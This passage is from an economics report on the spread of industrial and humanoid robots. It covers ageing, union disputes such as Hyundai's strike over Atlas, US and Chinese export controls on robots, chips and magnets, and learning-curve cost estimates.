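The best evidence comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*. They start from the fact that people tend to leave manual production work as they get older. When a country has fewer workers aged 21 to 55 for every older one, production wages rise and more machines become worth buying. In their model, a company automates a task if

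production wage ÷ worker's output relative to a machine's > cost of renting the machine

This is the same comparison that a factory makes when it works out a payback period.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the idea on 60 countries, using IFR robot counts for 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of older to younger workers between 1990 and 2025, which was partly a forecast. The average number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the faster-ageing half of the countries, and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the other half.

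Ageing alone explains about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "close to a half", but this seems to come from a calculation that also accounts for each country's region.

Ageing affects robot adoption enough to matter for the race. The ratio of older to younger workers was due to rise by 0.51 in Germany and 0.28 in the United States, a difference of roughly 0.2. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each increase of 1 in the ratio adds 0.73 robots per thousand workers a year. Over 21 years, Germany's faster ageing adds about 3 robots per thousand workers (0.73 × 0.2 × 21), which is about half of its lead over the United States in robot adoption.

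Robots could also cause ageing, because a country with many robots might attract fewer immigrants, who are usually young. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later robots can't have affected. The estimate rose only from 0.73 to 0.78. It also held up when they allowed for education, union bargaining and dismissal rules. Ageing countries did not buy more computers or hand-operated machine tools, so their companies were not simply investing more in everything.

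Newer data only partly fit the theory. The table shows each country's robots per worker divided by the American figure, using the paper's numbers for 2014 and the IFR's for 2024.

| Country | Robots per worker in 2014 (US = 1) | Robots per worker in 2024 (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Germany | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Japan | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |

The 2014 figures include construction, mining and utility workers, while those for 2024 cover only manufacturing, so small changes are unreliable. South Korea, which is ageing fastest, has pulled far ahead, as the theory predicts. But Germany's lead over the United States seems to have shrunk, even though Germany is still ageing faster.

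Japan's installations fell by 19% in 2025 despite its ageing population, but this is weak evidence against the theory. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain how a country's stock of robots grows over decades, while installations in a single year depend much more on whether carmakers and electronics companies are expanding. Even in 2025, Japan installed more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States. The study left Japan out because the IFR had changed what it counted as a Japanese robot.

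A shortage of workers gives a company a reason to automate its existing production, but not to expand it. The company can also respond by building its next factory abroad, as Japanese carmakers have often done. Ageing therefore encourages robot use most in countries where companies still want to manufacture.

### How unions can speed up automation or stop it

If a union raises wages by 10%, the most a factory should pay for a robot also rises by about 10%, before upkeep. But if the union wins a job guarantee, a robot is worth less to the company, because it can't dismiss the worker whom the robot replaces. The company then gains nothing until somebody retires or leaves, unless the robot lets it produce more.

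Dismissal rules can also both discourage and encourage the use of robots. They make it harder to cut labour costs by installing a robot, but they make companies wary of hiring too, and a robot can spare a company from taking on someone who will be expensive to lay off.

Most of the research finds more robots where workers have more power. In *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023), Presidente found that countries with labour-friendly institutions invest more in industrial robots, especially in industries where companies have to spend a lot on a plant before it earns anything. Such companies are vulnerable to strikes because an idle plant still costs money, and using robots reduces that risk. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), Belloc, Burdin and Landini found that, among more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, those with a works council or another form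 of employee representation were more likely to use robots.

Neither study proves that unions cause automation, because large, profitable factories are more likely to have both a works council and robots, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. But the results make it hard to argue that strong unions generally keep robots out.

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that in Germany, workers already employed in industries that adopted robots were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different job. Factories cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. Unions may have less reason to fight robots if their existing members keep their jobs.

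Humanoids may give German works councils more power than factory arms did. By law, a works council has to agree before a company introduces equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A humanoid that walks among workers with its cameras running can monitor them, unlike most caged welding arms.

### Hyundai's union and Atlas

The most prominent dispute over humanoids is at Hyundai, where the robots have not yet arrived. Hyundai presented the production version of Atlas in January 2026. Its Korean union responded that month in a letter, promising that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without a union-management agreement, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan, sees threat to jobs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) quotes the union as saying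 that the robots were "aimed at cutting labor costs".

The union wanted the right to negotiate and settle pay, jobs and transfers before robots arrived, not a permanent ban, 张 reported on the Chinese site Huxiu. It also asked for fixed monthly pay for some workers, because robots could reduce their overtime, and therefore their income, long before they replaced anyone.

In June, more than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike. Its demands included guaranteed jobs and working conditions "related to AI", and bonuses equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). From 13 July, workers on each shift stopped work two hours early. The Wall Street Journal called this the first stoppage in the car industry to address humanoids, according to *Hyundai workers in South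 Korea strike over humanoids* (Semafor, 2026).

Hyundai rejected that description, saying the union's demands were mainly about wages, bonuses and the retirement age (Ars Technica, *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks with striking workers*, 2026). *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) also lists pay, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the points of conflict, and does not mention robots. But *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) names robotics as one of the main issues that delayed a settlement, and the settlement covers robotics. Robots were evidently part of the dispute, but disagreements over money would probably have caused a strike without them.

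The union struck for 60 hours in total, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of 55,200 cars not built and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales. Hyundai's own estimate was lower, at more than 1 trillion won.

A strike of this size can cost more than the first robots would save. If a tenth of the 2.3 trillion won was lost profit, 1,000 Atlas robots that each saved about 90 million won a year by replacing one Korean worker would need more than two and a half years to save that amount, even if the robots were free. But Presidente's findings suggest that frequent strikes also make robots more attractive in the long run.

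Hyundai and its union reached a deal on 25 August. Hyundai will keep the union informed about new technology and work with it to respond to changes in the industry, and the union accepts that robotics is essential to the company's survival. Hyundai will also hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the deal as a trade between the speed of automation and job security.

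Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast, or 48.4% of all members, in a result announced on 1 September. Critics on the left consider it a defeat. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) points out that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade, twenty times as many as it has promised to create.

None of the reported terms gives the union the veto it claimed in January. That claim will be tested only when Hyundai tries to bring Atlas into a Korean factory, and as of July it had set no date for that. Hyundai will send the robots first to Georgia, where the Korean union has no say. The Georgia factory is also new and highly automated, with about 750 robots for 1,450 employees when it opened, so Hyundai had other reasons to start there. Still, a strong union in one country can lead a company to gain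 its first experience with robots in another.

### The American dockworkers' limits on automation

American dockworkers have won the kind of veto that Hyundai's union wanted. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The employers soon offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. Almost 99% of voting members approved the contract the following month, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

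The contract bans fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated cranes, which do part of each lift by themselves, but only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protection. Port cranes are not industrial robots by the IFR's definition, but the contract shows how a union can keep out a technology that already works elsewhere. Qingdao and Shanghai have had automated container terminals since 2017.

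The dockworkers have unusual power because importers can't easily send their goods another way. If workers at a furniture factory refused robots, the factory would lose orders to competitors and the workers would risk their jobs.

The dockworkers' union on the American west coast, by contrast, accepted automation in its 2008 contract in return for pay and other guarantees, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have automated terminals. The two unions work under the same national labour law, so whether workers block machines depends on what the employer offers in exchange as well as on the law.

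### A dismissed worker in Beijing

China has no independent unions that could negotiate such a contract, but its labour law gives individual workers some protection. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a model case about a man who had collected map data by hand. His employer switched to AI and dismissed him, arguing that a "major change in objective circumstances" had made his contract impossible to fulfil, which is a legal ground for dismissal in China.

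The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own decision, not an event beyond its control. They expected the employer to offer retraining or another suitable job first. Model cases do not bind other tribunals, but they show how the authorities want similar disputes decided. The same reasoning would cover a worker replaced by a robot.

The ruling makes sudden dismissals more expensive, but an employer can still buy robots and let fixed-term contracts run out. Migrant workers need the protection most but get the least from it, because many have no written contract to enforce.

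### What surveys say about public attitudes

Recent international surveys mostly ask about AI rather than robots. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%. The survey did not include China.

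The public relations company Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). In China, 54% of respondents embraced the growing use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. The difference is too large to dismiss, but the real one is probably smaller. Online polls in China reach educated city-dwellers more than migrant workers, and some people may not want to criticise a technology that the government promotes.

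In a European Commission Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people across the European Union, published in 2025, 62% had a positive view of robots and AI at work. More than 70% thought these technologies increased productivity.

Public attitudes to AI don't reliably predict which countries install factory robots. Americans are among the most worried about AI, yet American factories are installing more robots. South Koreans are the least worried, but their largest carmaker had a strike partly about humanoids. A factory doesn't need public approval to buy a welding arm, though the workers next to it may have a lot of influence over the decision. Public opinion should matter more once humanoids work in shops, hospitals and homes, where customers can refuse to deal with them.

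### Is China more willing to use robots?

Chinese factories install about as many robots per worker as American factories, although each robot saves much less in wages, which suggests that China is more willing to use them. Cheap installation and subsidies explain part of this, but managers also have to want the robots. No independent union can stop them, and the government aims to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker by 2030, according to Chang and colleagues.

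By Acemoglu and Restrepo's reasoning, China's ageing population should also increase demand for robots for decades, whatever the government does.

Other pressures discourage the use of robots in China. Chang and colleagues put youth unemployment at around 17% and count nearly 300 million migrant workers, who typically have insecure jobs and no social safety net. They also cite an estimate that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, and report growing public anxiety about job security. The Communist Party has long worried about social stability, which mass layoffs would directly threaten.

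A country can have high youth unemployment and a shortage of factory workers at the same time. Many of the young people without jobs are graduates who hope for office work, while garment factories struggle to recruit. A robot that fills a vacancy on a sewing line does not take a job that an unemployed graduate wanted, but it could take one from a 50-year-old migrant with few alternatives.

At the present pace, robots should replace fewer Chinese factory workers each year than retire. Even if each robot that Chinese factories installed in 2025 replaced three workers, together they would replace about 1.1 million people, or 1% of the country's manufacturing employees. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of employees retire each year. The 70% estimate would become a political problem only if robots spread many times faster than they do now, or if the job losses were concentrated in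 a few cities and industries.

Officials have so far changed their language more than their plans. In a policy document from August 2025, they asked citizens to think of AI as "empowerment" rather than "substitution". Chang and colleagues see signs in the new five-year plan that the government is paying more attention to job losses. But they also think it does not intend to build a welfare state, the most obvious way to protect displaced workers, and that it considers the risk worth taking.

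China is therefore probably more willing than the United States to put robots into factories, mainly because its government and managers want them and workers have few ways to object. But Chinese officials could suddenly restrict robots if laid-off workers began to protest, whereas an American dockworkers' contract sets limits that companies can plan around until 2030. Sudden restrictions would be most likely in an export slump, when factories would be cutting jobs anyway and people could easily blame robots.

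## How far can one country hold back another by controlling trade?

In 2026 the United States and China both restricted trade in robots. The United States stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots in July, and China will require licences for some robot exports from 29 December.

A trade control does serious damage only if there are few other suppliers, buyers need a long time to switch to them, and buyers have little in stock. The loss can be roughly estimated:

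months of lost production = share of supply cut off × (months needed to replace it − months the stock can fill the gap)

Suppose a robot maker gets 90% of its magnets from a country that stops selling them. The maker needs 18 months to switch suppliers and has enough stock to fill the gap for three months, so it loses 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 months of production. If that country had supplied only 30%, the same stock would last nine months and the loss would be 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 months.

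The government must also be able to enforce the rule. Customs officers can stop an 80 kg robot much more easily than a file sent over the internet.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

Nearly every electronic device needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC refuses authorisation to anything on its "Covered List" of security threats, and a 2019 law requires it to add whatever the national security agencies tell it to. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" and connected power inverters to the list (public notice DA 26-786, 2026). The US government had already used the list against Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, as Constantin (2026) notes in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*.

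The ban covers robots that move along the ground, weigh more than 2 kg, work at a distance from their operator and have sensors, control software and a network connection, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). This includes robot dogs, vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers as well as humanoids. In August the FCC said the ban may also apply to driverless warehouse carts that follow fixed paths, according to the law firm Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Fixed industrial arms are exempt, so the ban hardly affects the kind of robot that does most of the work in American factories.

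In August, the FCC narrowed the ban on inverters to those that work alongside the public grid. The ban therefore does not cover the electronics that drive a robot's motors, even though they also turn direct current into alternating current.

Robots from allied countries also count as foreign, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). A maker can ask the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for an exemption, but it must disclose its owners and suppliers and present a plan for manufacturing in the United States. The first exemption for robots went to four lawnmower platforms from the Swedish company Husqvarna in September. Davis's *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* (2026) reports that virtually no robots met the ban's requirements when it began.

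The ban applies only to new models. Shops can still import and sell robots that the FCC had already authorised, owners can keep using them, and the ban does not apply to federal agencies' purchases, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Makers can update the software of authorised models until at least the start of 2029, but they need a waiver to change the hardware.

A Chinese company that redesigns its robots every year will therefore have to keep selling Americans an old model. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun argue in *准入式贸易管控* (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026) that this makes the ban far more damaging than ordinary trade controls for companies that depend on the American market and update their products often. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reports similar concerns among Chinese robot makers.

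The immediate loss to the Chinese industry as a whole is small. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that only about 12% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026 were Chinese robots sold abroad. Even if all of those had gone to the United States, the loss would have been about 2,300 robots, while worldwide shipments had more than tripled in a year. A Morningstar analyst quoted in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) thinks the ban won't materially slow China's development of humanoids, because its home market and other export markets are large enough.

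### Does a robot with Chinese parts count as foreign?

The ban on foreign drones covers their "critical components", but the robot ban doesn't list any parts. An American company can therefore still import Chinese joints, motors and magnets. To count as American, however, the robot has to pass the government's "Buy American" test. According to Crowell, the maker must build it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029.

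American humanoids could fail this test. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 on average from elsewhere. Counterpoint estimates that Tesla's Optimus costs $60,000 to make. Chinese actuators at $22,000 would be 37% of that cost, which is more than the 35% allowed for foreign components, even before counting any Chinese parts in the hands or battery.

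Companies can probably get around this, because the Buy American test generally considers only the components that go directly into the finished product, not the parts inside them. If Tesla assembled its actuators in Texas from Chinese gears and magnets, the actuators should count as American. The rule therefore encourages companies to assemble actuators in the United States, but does much less to bring back the difficult work of making the parts.

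Tesla was still looking for suppliers in China after the ban. According to industry sources cited by the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026), its robotics team was inspecting factories in the Shanghai region in September 2026, and several companies had received orders. If Washington extended the ban to critical components, as it did for drones, Tesla would have to replace those suppliers or get an exemption.

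### Cameras, maps and remote control

A mobile robot needs cameras and usually a map of its surroundings to find its way. Images and maps of a power station or a weapons factory would be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Anyone who can send the robot new software may also be able to take control of it. The agencies behind the American ban warned that foreign governments could use robots to "surveil Americans" or could "remotely commandeer" the robots.

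As evidence of these risks, the agencies cited specific security incidents involving foreign robots, including a vulnerability discovered in early 2026, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The Pentagon has also put Unitree on its list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military or help it, a claim Beijing rejects.

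China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was misusing national security to protect American companies, and warned of countermeasures, according to Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots*. The details of the ban partly support that accusation. The ban blocks a new Swedish lawnmower but lets shops keep selling Chinese robots that the FCC authorised before July. It also depends on where a robot and its parts come from, not on how secure the software is, so an American robot with a badly protected internet connection would pass.

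But the agencies gave a second reason for the ban, that relying on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and the armed forces if supplies stopped. Restricting robots by country of origin makes sense for that purpose. The ban is better suited to creating an American robot industry than to stopping spying.

### Tariffs on factory robots

Robots outside the FCC ban may face tariffs instead. In September 2025 the Trump administration began an investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The investigation covered industrial robots and much other factory machinery, including computer-controlled lathes, milling and grinding machines, presses and laser cutters, according to ifeng's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税* (2026).

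The investigation concluded that American factories could not meet the country's demand for these machines and that dependence on imports was a threat. President Trump accepted these findings on 28 October 2026 in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), but chose talks over immediate tariffs. The 180-day period for talks ends in late April 2027. After that, he could impose tariffs or quotas, or pay companies to invest in American production.

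Tariffs would mainly hit allies. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) told the investigation that Japan, Germany and South Korea lead the industry. Much of the American demand came from Japanese and South Korean companies that built factories in the United States.

A tariff would slow American automation, though not by much where wages are high. In the earlier example, a $50,000 robot arm costs $100,000 to install and saves $151,000 a year. A 25% tariff on the arm alone would lengthen the payback period by one month. If the tariff also applied to everything else in the installation, the payback period would lengthen by three months in total.

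The damage to parts makers could be greater. Robert Little, a former robotics strategy chief at the American company Novanta, is particularly worried about the shortage of American sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to Yam News' *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安* (2026). A company making those gears in the United States would need grinding machines, many of which are Japanese or German, and the tariff could raise their prices too.

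### Are robot computers under the American chip controls?

American chip controls are aimed at data centres, and Nvidia's Jetson Thor appears to fall just outside them. The Commerce Department's rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

T5000 score = 517 × 8 = 4,136

Under US export rules, a chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres needs a licence for export to China only if its total processing performance is 4,800 or more, not counting speed gained by skipping zeros. The T5000, Nvidia's most powerful Thor module, reaches 86% of that threshold, so it appears not to need a licence. Nvidia's behaviour fits this reading, since several Chinese robot makers were among the first to receive Thor, and Nvidia presented a Thor-powered humanoid with Unitree in June 2026.

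Future robot computers may exceed the US export limit. A module 17% faster than the T5000 would cross the threshold. Tesla's AI5, at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, would score 8,000 to 9,600. Unless Washington raises the limit, Nvidia may have to make a slower version of Thor's successor for China, as it has done with other chips.

Washington can also restrict sales to a particular company. If the Commerce Department put Unitree on its Entity List, Nvidia would need a licence to supply it with Thor. Unitree is on a Pentagon list, but that list does not itself prohibit exports.

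If Washington did cut off Thor, Chinese companies could turn to stockpiles and smuggling. A maker of 10,000 robots could buy a year's supply of T5000 modules in advance for about $50 million, and the modules are small enough to hide easily. Startups would suffer most, because they would have to rewrite their software for Chinese chips. Nvidia would lose at most about $500 million a year, assuming that each of the 100,000 humanoids China forecasts for 2026 would otherwise have contained a T5000. That is little money for Nvidia, but the ban would give Chinese developers a much stronger reason to leave its software for good.

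Controls on data-centre chips affect robots less directly, through the training of their AI models. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres to get around American export controls. Since 19 November 2026, foreign data centres have needed licences for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported that Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill in early December.

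These rules probably hurt Chinese chatbot companies more than robot makers, because robot models are small enough to train on far fewer chips, including Chinese ones. But any delay in general AI models would eventually delay the robots built on them.

### China's licences for legged robots

China's new rules are narrower than many headlines suggest. Announcement No. 63 of 2026, from the Ministry of Commerce and the customs administration, requires an export licence for a legged robot that meets any one of the limits below. The movement limits are higher for wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs.

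| Characteristic | Legged robots | Wheel-legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load | 80 kg or more with battery, or 65 kg or more without | same |
| Stable operation | at 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | same |
| Communications | radio set or satellite link | same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump length | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
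| Climbing height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

However, robots with one or two legs are exempt unless they can join up into a controlled machine. Humanoids therefore don't need a licence as hardware, whatever their weight, and the rules mainly affect large robot dogs. Modern Robotics & A.I. relied on early news coverage and explained that Unitree's R1 humanoid was far below the weight limit, but the limit would not apply to it.

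A joint needs a licence only if its maker designed it specifically for controlled robots and it produces more than 200 N·m of torque and more than 100 N·m per kilogram of its own weight. A joint that produces 210 N·m would need a licence only if it weighed less than 2.1 kg. Joints designed for a two-legged robot like Optimus do not need a licence, because they are not designed for a controlled robot, although Ars Technica considered the rule on joints the biggest warning sign for American companies, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

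The rules for software and know-how are much broader, because they cover legged robots of every type, including humanoids. They apply to operating systems, simulators, cloud platforms and systems for collecting data and training models, if developers made them specifically for legged robots. The know-how includes the design of arms, dexterous hands and flexible joints, as well as navigation and the control of groups of robots. Under these rules, a Chinese company can export a robot hand without a licence, but it needs a licence to send a foreign partner the technology behind a hand designed for legged robots. Motion control for basic research is exempt.

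The announcement does not explain how the software rule applies to an exempt humanoid that leaves China with its operating system installed. If customs officials demanded a licence for the software, the hardware exemption would do little for exporters. Exporters must also declare the specifications of goods close to the limits, and customs can hold a shipment while it checks doubtful declarations, so even exempt products could be delayed.

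China's commerce ministry says the controlled items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). It has promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. The military argument is plausible for a robot dog that can cross rubble in the desert or the Arctic, but less so for a general training system for humanoids. The controls may also be retaliation, since they were announced four months after the FCC ban and less than two weeks after the new American rule on data centres, though the Chinese government has not said so.

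The hardware controls are unlikely to hurt the United States. Boston Dynamics makes a robot dog, and the FCC ban already keeps out new Chinese models. Some Chinese companies have more to lose. Most of the nearly 32,000 robots that Unitree made in 2025 were four-legged, though many were probably too small to need a licence. Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2% after the announcement (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*), but Chinese markets also fell that day.

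China's controls on know-how could matter more. The US government wants robots and their joints made in America, and Chinese suppliers could help by building factories there, as they have done for carmakers elsewhere. The Chinese government can now refuse to let them take their designs for legged robots abroad. These controls will be harder to enforce than controls on hardware, because engineers can change employers and files are easy to copy. But a large Chinese supplier that does most of its business in China is unlikely to defy the government.

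### Rare-earth magnets

China's strongest control is on magnets. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. Two of these elements, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong when they heat up, as in a robot joint holding a heavy load.

Tesla is the best-documented case of a robot maker affected by China's export licences for magnets. Elon Musk told analysts in April 2025 that the licences had affected production of the Optimus robot and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not have a military use. Carmakers had the same problem, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May. China's magnet exports that month were about three quarters lower than a year before, according to Chinese customs data. They had recovered by August, as officials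 approved more licences.

In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider controls, which would have covered even some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It then suspended them until 10 November 2026 as part of a truce with Washington, which left the April 2025 licences in place. In June 2026 the commerce ministry issued an announcement on how it handles reports of illegal exports of strategic minerals (MOFCOM, 2026).

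Magnets meet the conditions for a damaging export control better than any other robot component. China has 90% of the world's capacity to make them, and new factories take years to build. After a dispute with China in 2010, Japan spent more than a decade reducing China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

The main weakness of China's magnet controls is that magnets are easy to stockpile. At 3 kg per robot, the magnets for 10,000 humanoids weigh only 30 tonnes, little more than one shipping container can carry. Tesla could have avoided the disruption of 2025 with a modest reserve. Building a reserve is harder now because companies must apply for licences, and officials may refuse unusually large orders. Complete motors from China generally don't need a magnet licence, but companies that buy them depend on China for another part.

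American magnet production could eventually supply robot makers, if not the whole economy. In 2025, MP Materials, an American mining company, announced plans to expand its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, with its largest factory due to start up in 2028. That would be enough for more than 3 million humanoids, although carmakers, electronics companies and the armed forces will want most of it.

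### What the restrictions cost both sides

The American ban also hinders American researchers. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots for AI development. They can keep buying authorised models such as older robot dogs, but new ones will be harder to get. Research laboratories can import some unauthorised robots under an exception limited to 4,000 units, but the FCC has proposed reducing that limit to 40, according to Wiley. The H2 Plus, Nvidia and Unitree's humanoid for researchers, came out only eight weeks before the ban.

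Losing all Chinese actuators would be expensive for American robot makers, but they could survive it. Morgan Stanley estimates that buying actuators elsewhere would add $36,000 to the cost of a humanoid, so a $60,000 robot would cost $96,000. If the maker sold it at cost and it did half a person's work on each of two shifts in Georgia, the payback period would rise from about 10 months to 17, still within the two years that many factories demand.

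The greater danger for the United States is delay. It takes two to three years to build and approve a new actuator line, and few companies outside China could supply actuators for hundreds of thousands of robots in the meantime. A sudden cut-off would do the most harm if it came as American robot production was growing quickly. While production is small, existing factories in Japan, Germany and Taiwan can fill more of the gap.

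Chinese suppliers would lose about $2.2 billion in actuator sales for every 100,000 American humanoids. Those orders would go to competitors such as Schaeffler and Hiwin, which could use the revenue to pay for the large production lines they lack.

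## Does an early lead in robots grow by itself?

Large orders pay for a supplier's new machines, and companies usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. A country that leads in robots could therefore undercut its competitors and sell even more. It could also collect more data for training robot models and eventually have robots build other robots. If these effects are strong, China's early lead in making humanoids could become very hard to reverse.

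### Lower costs with every doubling

Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, observed in 1936 that aircraft factories needed less labour per plane as they gained experience. In the usual form of his rule, the learning curve, each doubling of total output cuts the cost of a unit by a fixed share, the learning rate:

new cost = old cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

Total output means every robot ever made. If it rose from 13,000 humanoids, roughly Omdia's count for 2025, to 100,000, that would be 2.94 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost would fall by 48% (0.8^2.94 = 0.52), so a $60,000 robot would cost about $31,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same rate to an output of a billion robots a year. That would take about 16.6 more doublings and make humanoids 97.5% cheaper.

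The 20% rate comes from solar panels, and other products have had very different rates. The table's figure for industrial robots comes from *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017), those for cars from *Fully electric and plug-in hybrid cars*, and the one for battery cells from Our World in Data. The lower battery figure comes from *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025).

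| Product | Learning rate | Cost cut from 13,000 to 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | about 50% | 87% |
| Electric cars in Germany, 2010–2016 | 23% | 54% |
| Solar panels | about 20% | 48% |
| Lithium-ion cells | 18.9% | 46% |
| Electric-car batteries, effect of experience alone | 7.5% | 21% |
| Plug-in hybrids in Germany, 2010–2016 | 6% | 17% |

The 50% rate has proved inaccurate. ARK, the American investment firm where Korus works, used it to forecast that companies would sell 3.4 million industrial robots in 2025 at under $11,000 each. IFR (2026) counted just over 600,000 installed that year, and even cheap models still cost about $20,000.

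Most learning rates exaggerate the effect of experience, because costs also fall for other reasons. If better materials and machines cut a product's cost by 10% a year, and total output happens to double every two years, the cost falls by 19% with each doubling even if nobody learns anything from making it.

Barwick and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Some battery suppliers gained experience faster because they sold to countries with generous electric-car subsidies, for reasons unrelated to their efficiency. They used these differences to estimate that each doubling of a supplier's experience cut its costs by 7.5%. Experience explained 35.5% of the fall in battery costs between 2013 and 2020, and technological progress across the industry explained another 39.9%.

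Another problem for humanoids is that many of their parts are already mass-produced. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) puts world production of cameras at 7 billion a year, so 100,000 extra robots will not make cameras cheaper. If only half of a robot's cost followed the 20% curve, reaching 100,000 units would cut the total cost by 24%. Joints and hands have the most room to become cheaper.

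### Does the leader keep the savings?

Chinese companies shipped about 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. If total output so far is split the same way, companies elsewhere would have to double their total output five times to reach China's current level. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, their costs would now be three times as high as Chinese costs. If each doubling cuts costs by 7.5%, they would be about 50% higher.

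The leader's cost advantage does not grow by itself. If both sides double their total output equally often, the ratio between their costs stays the same. The advantage grows only if the leader's total output rises by a larger percentage, which can happen if its low prices win more sales. But a company that has made 500 robots can double its total with one order for 500 more, while a company that has made 10,000 needs orders for another 10,000.

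Experience also crosses borders when companies trade. Barwick and colleagues calculated who gained from electric-car subsidies, including the gains from cheaper batteries. China kept 92.6% of the benefit of its own subsidies, because its carmakers bought batteries at home and its drivers bought few foreign cars. The United States and Canada kept 49% of the benefit of American subsidies, while battery suppliers in Japan and South Korea got 28%. The European Union kept 26% of the benefit of its subsidies.

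China's humanoid industry resembles its electric-car industry in this respect because its robot makers buy most of their parts from nearby suppliers. American robot makers can still share the savings by buying Chinese joints, which the American ban on new foreign robots does not cover. Extending the ban to parts would keep more of the benefit of Chinese experience inside China.

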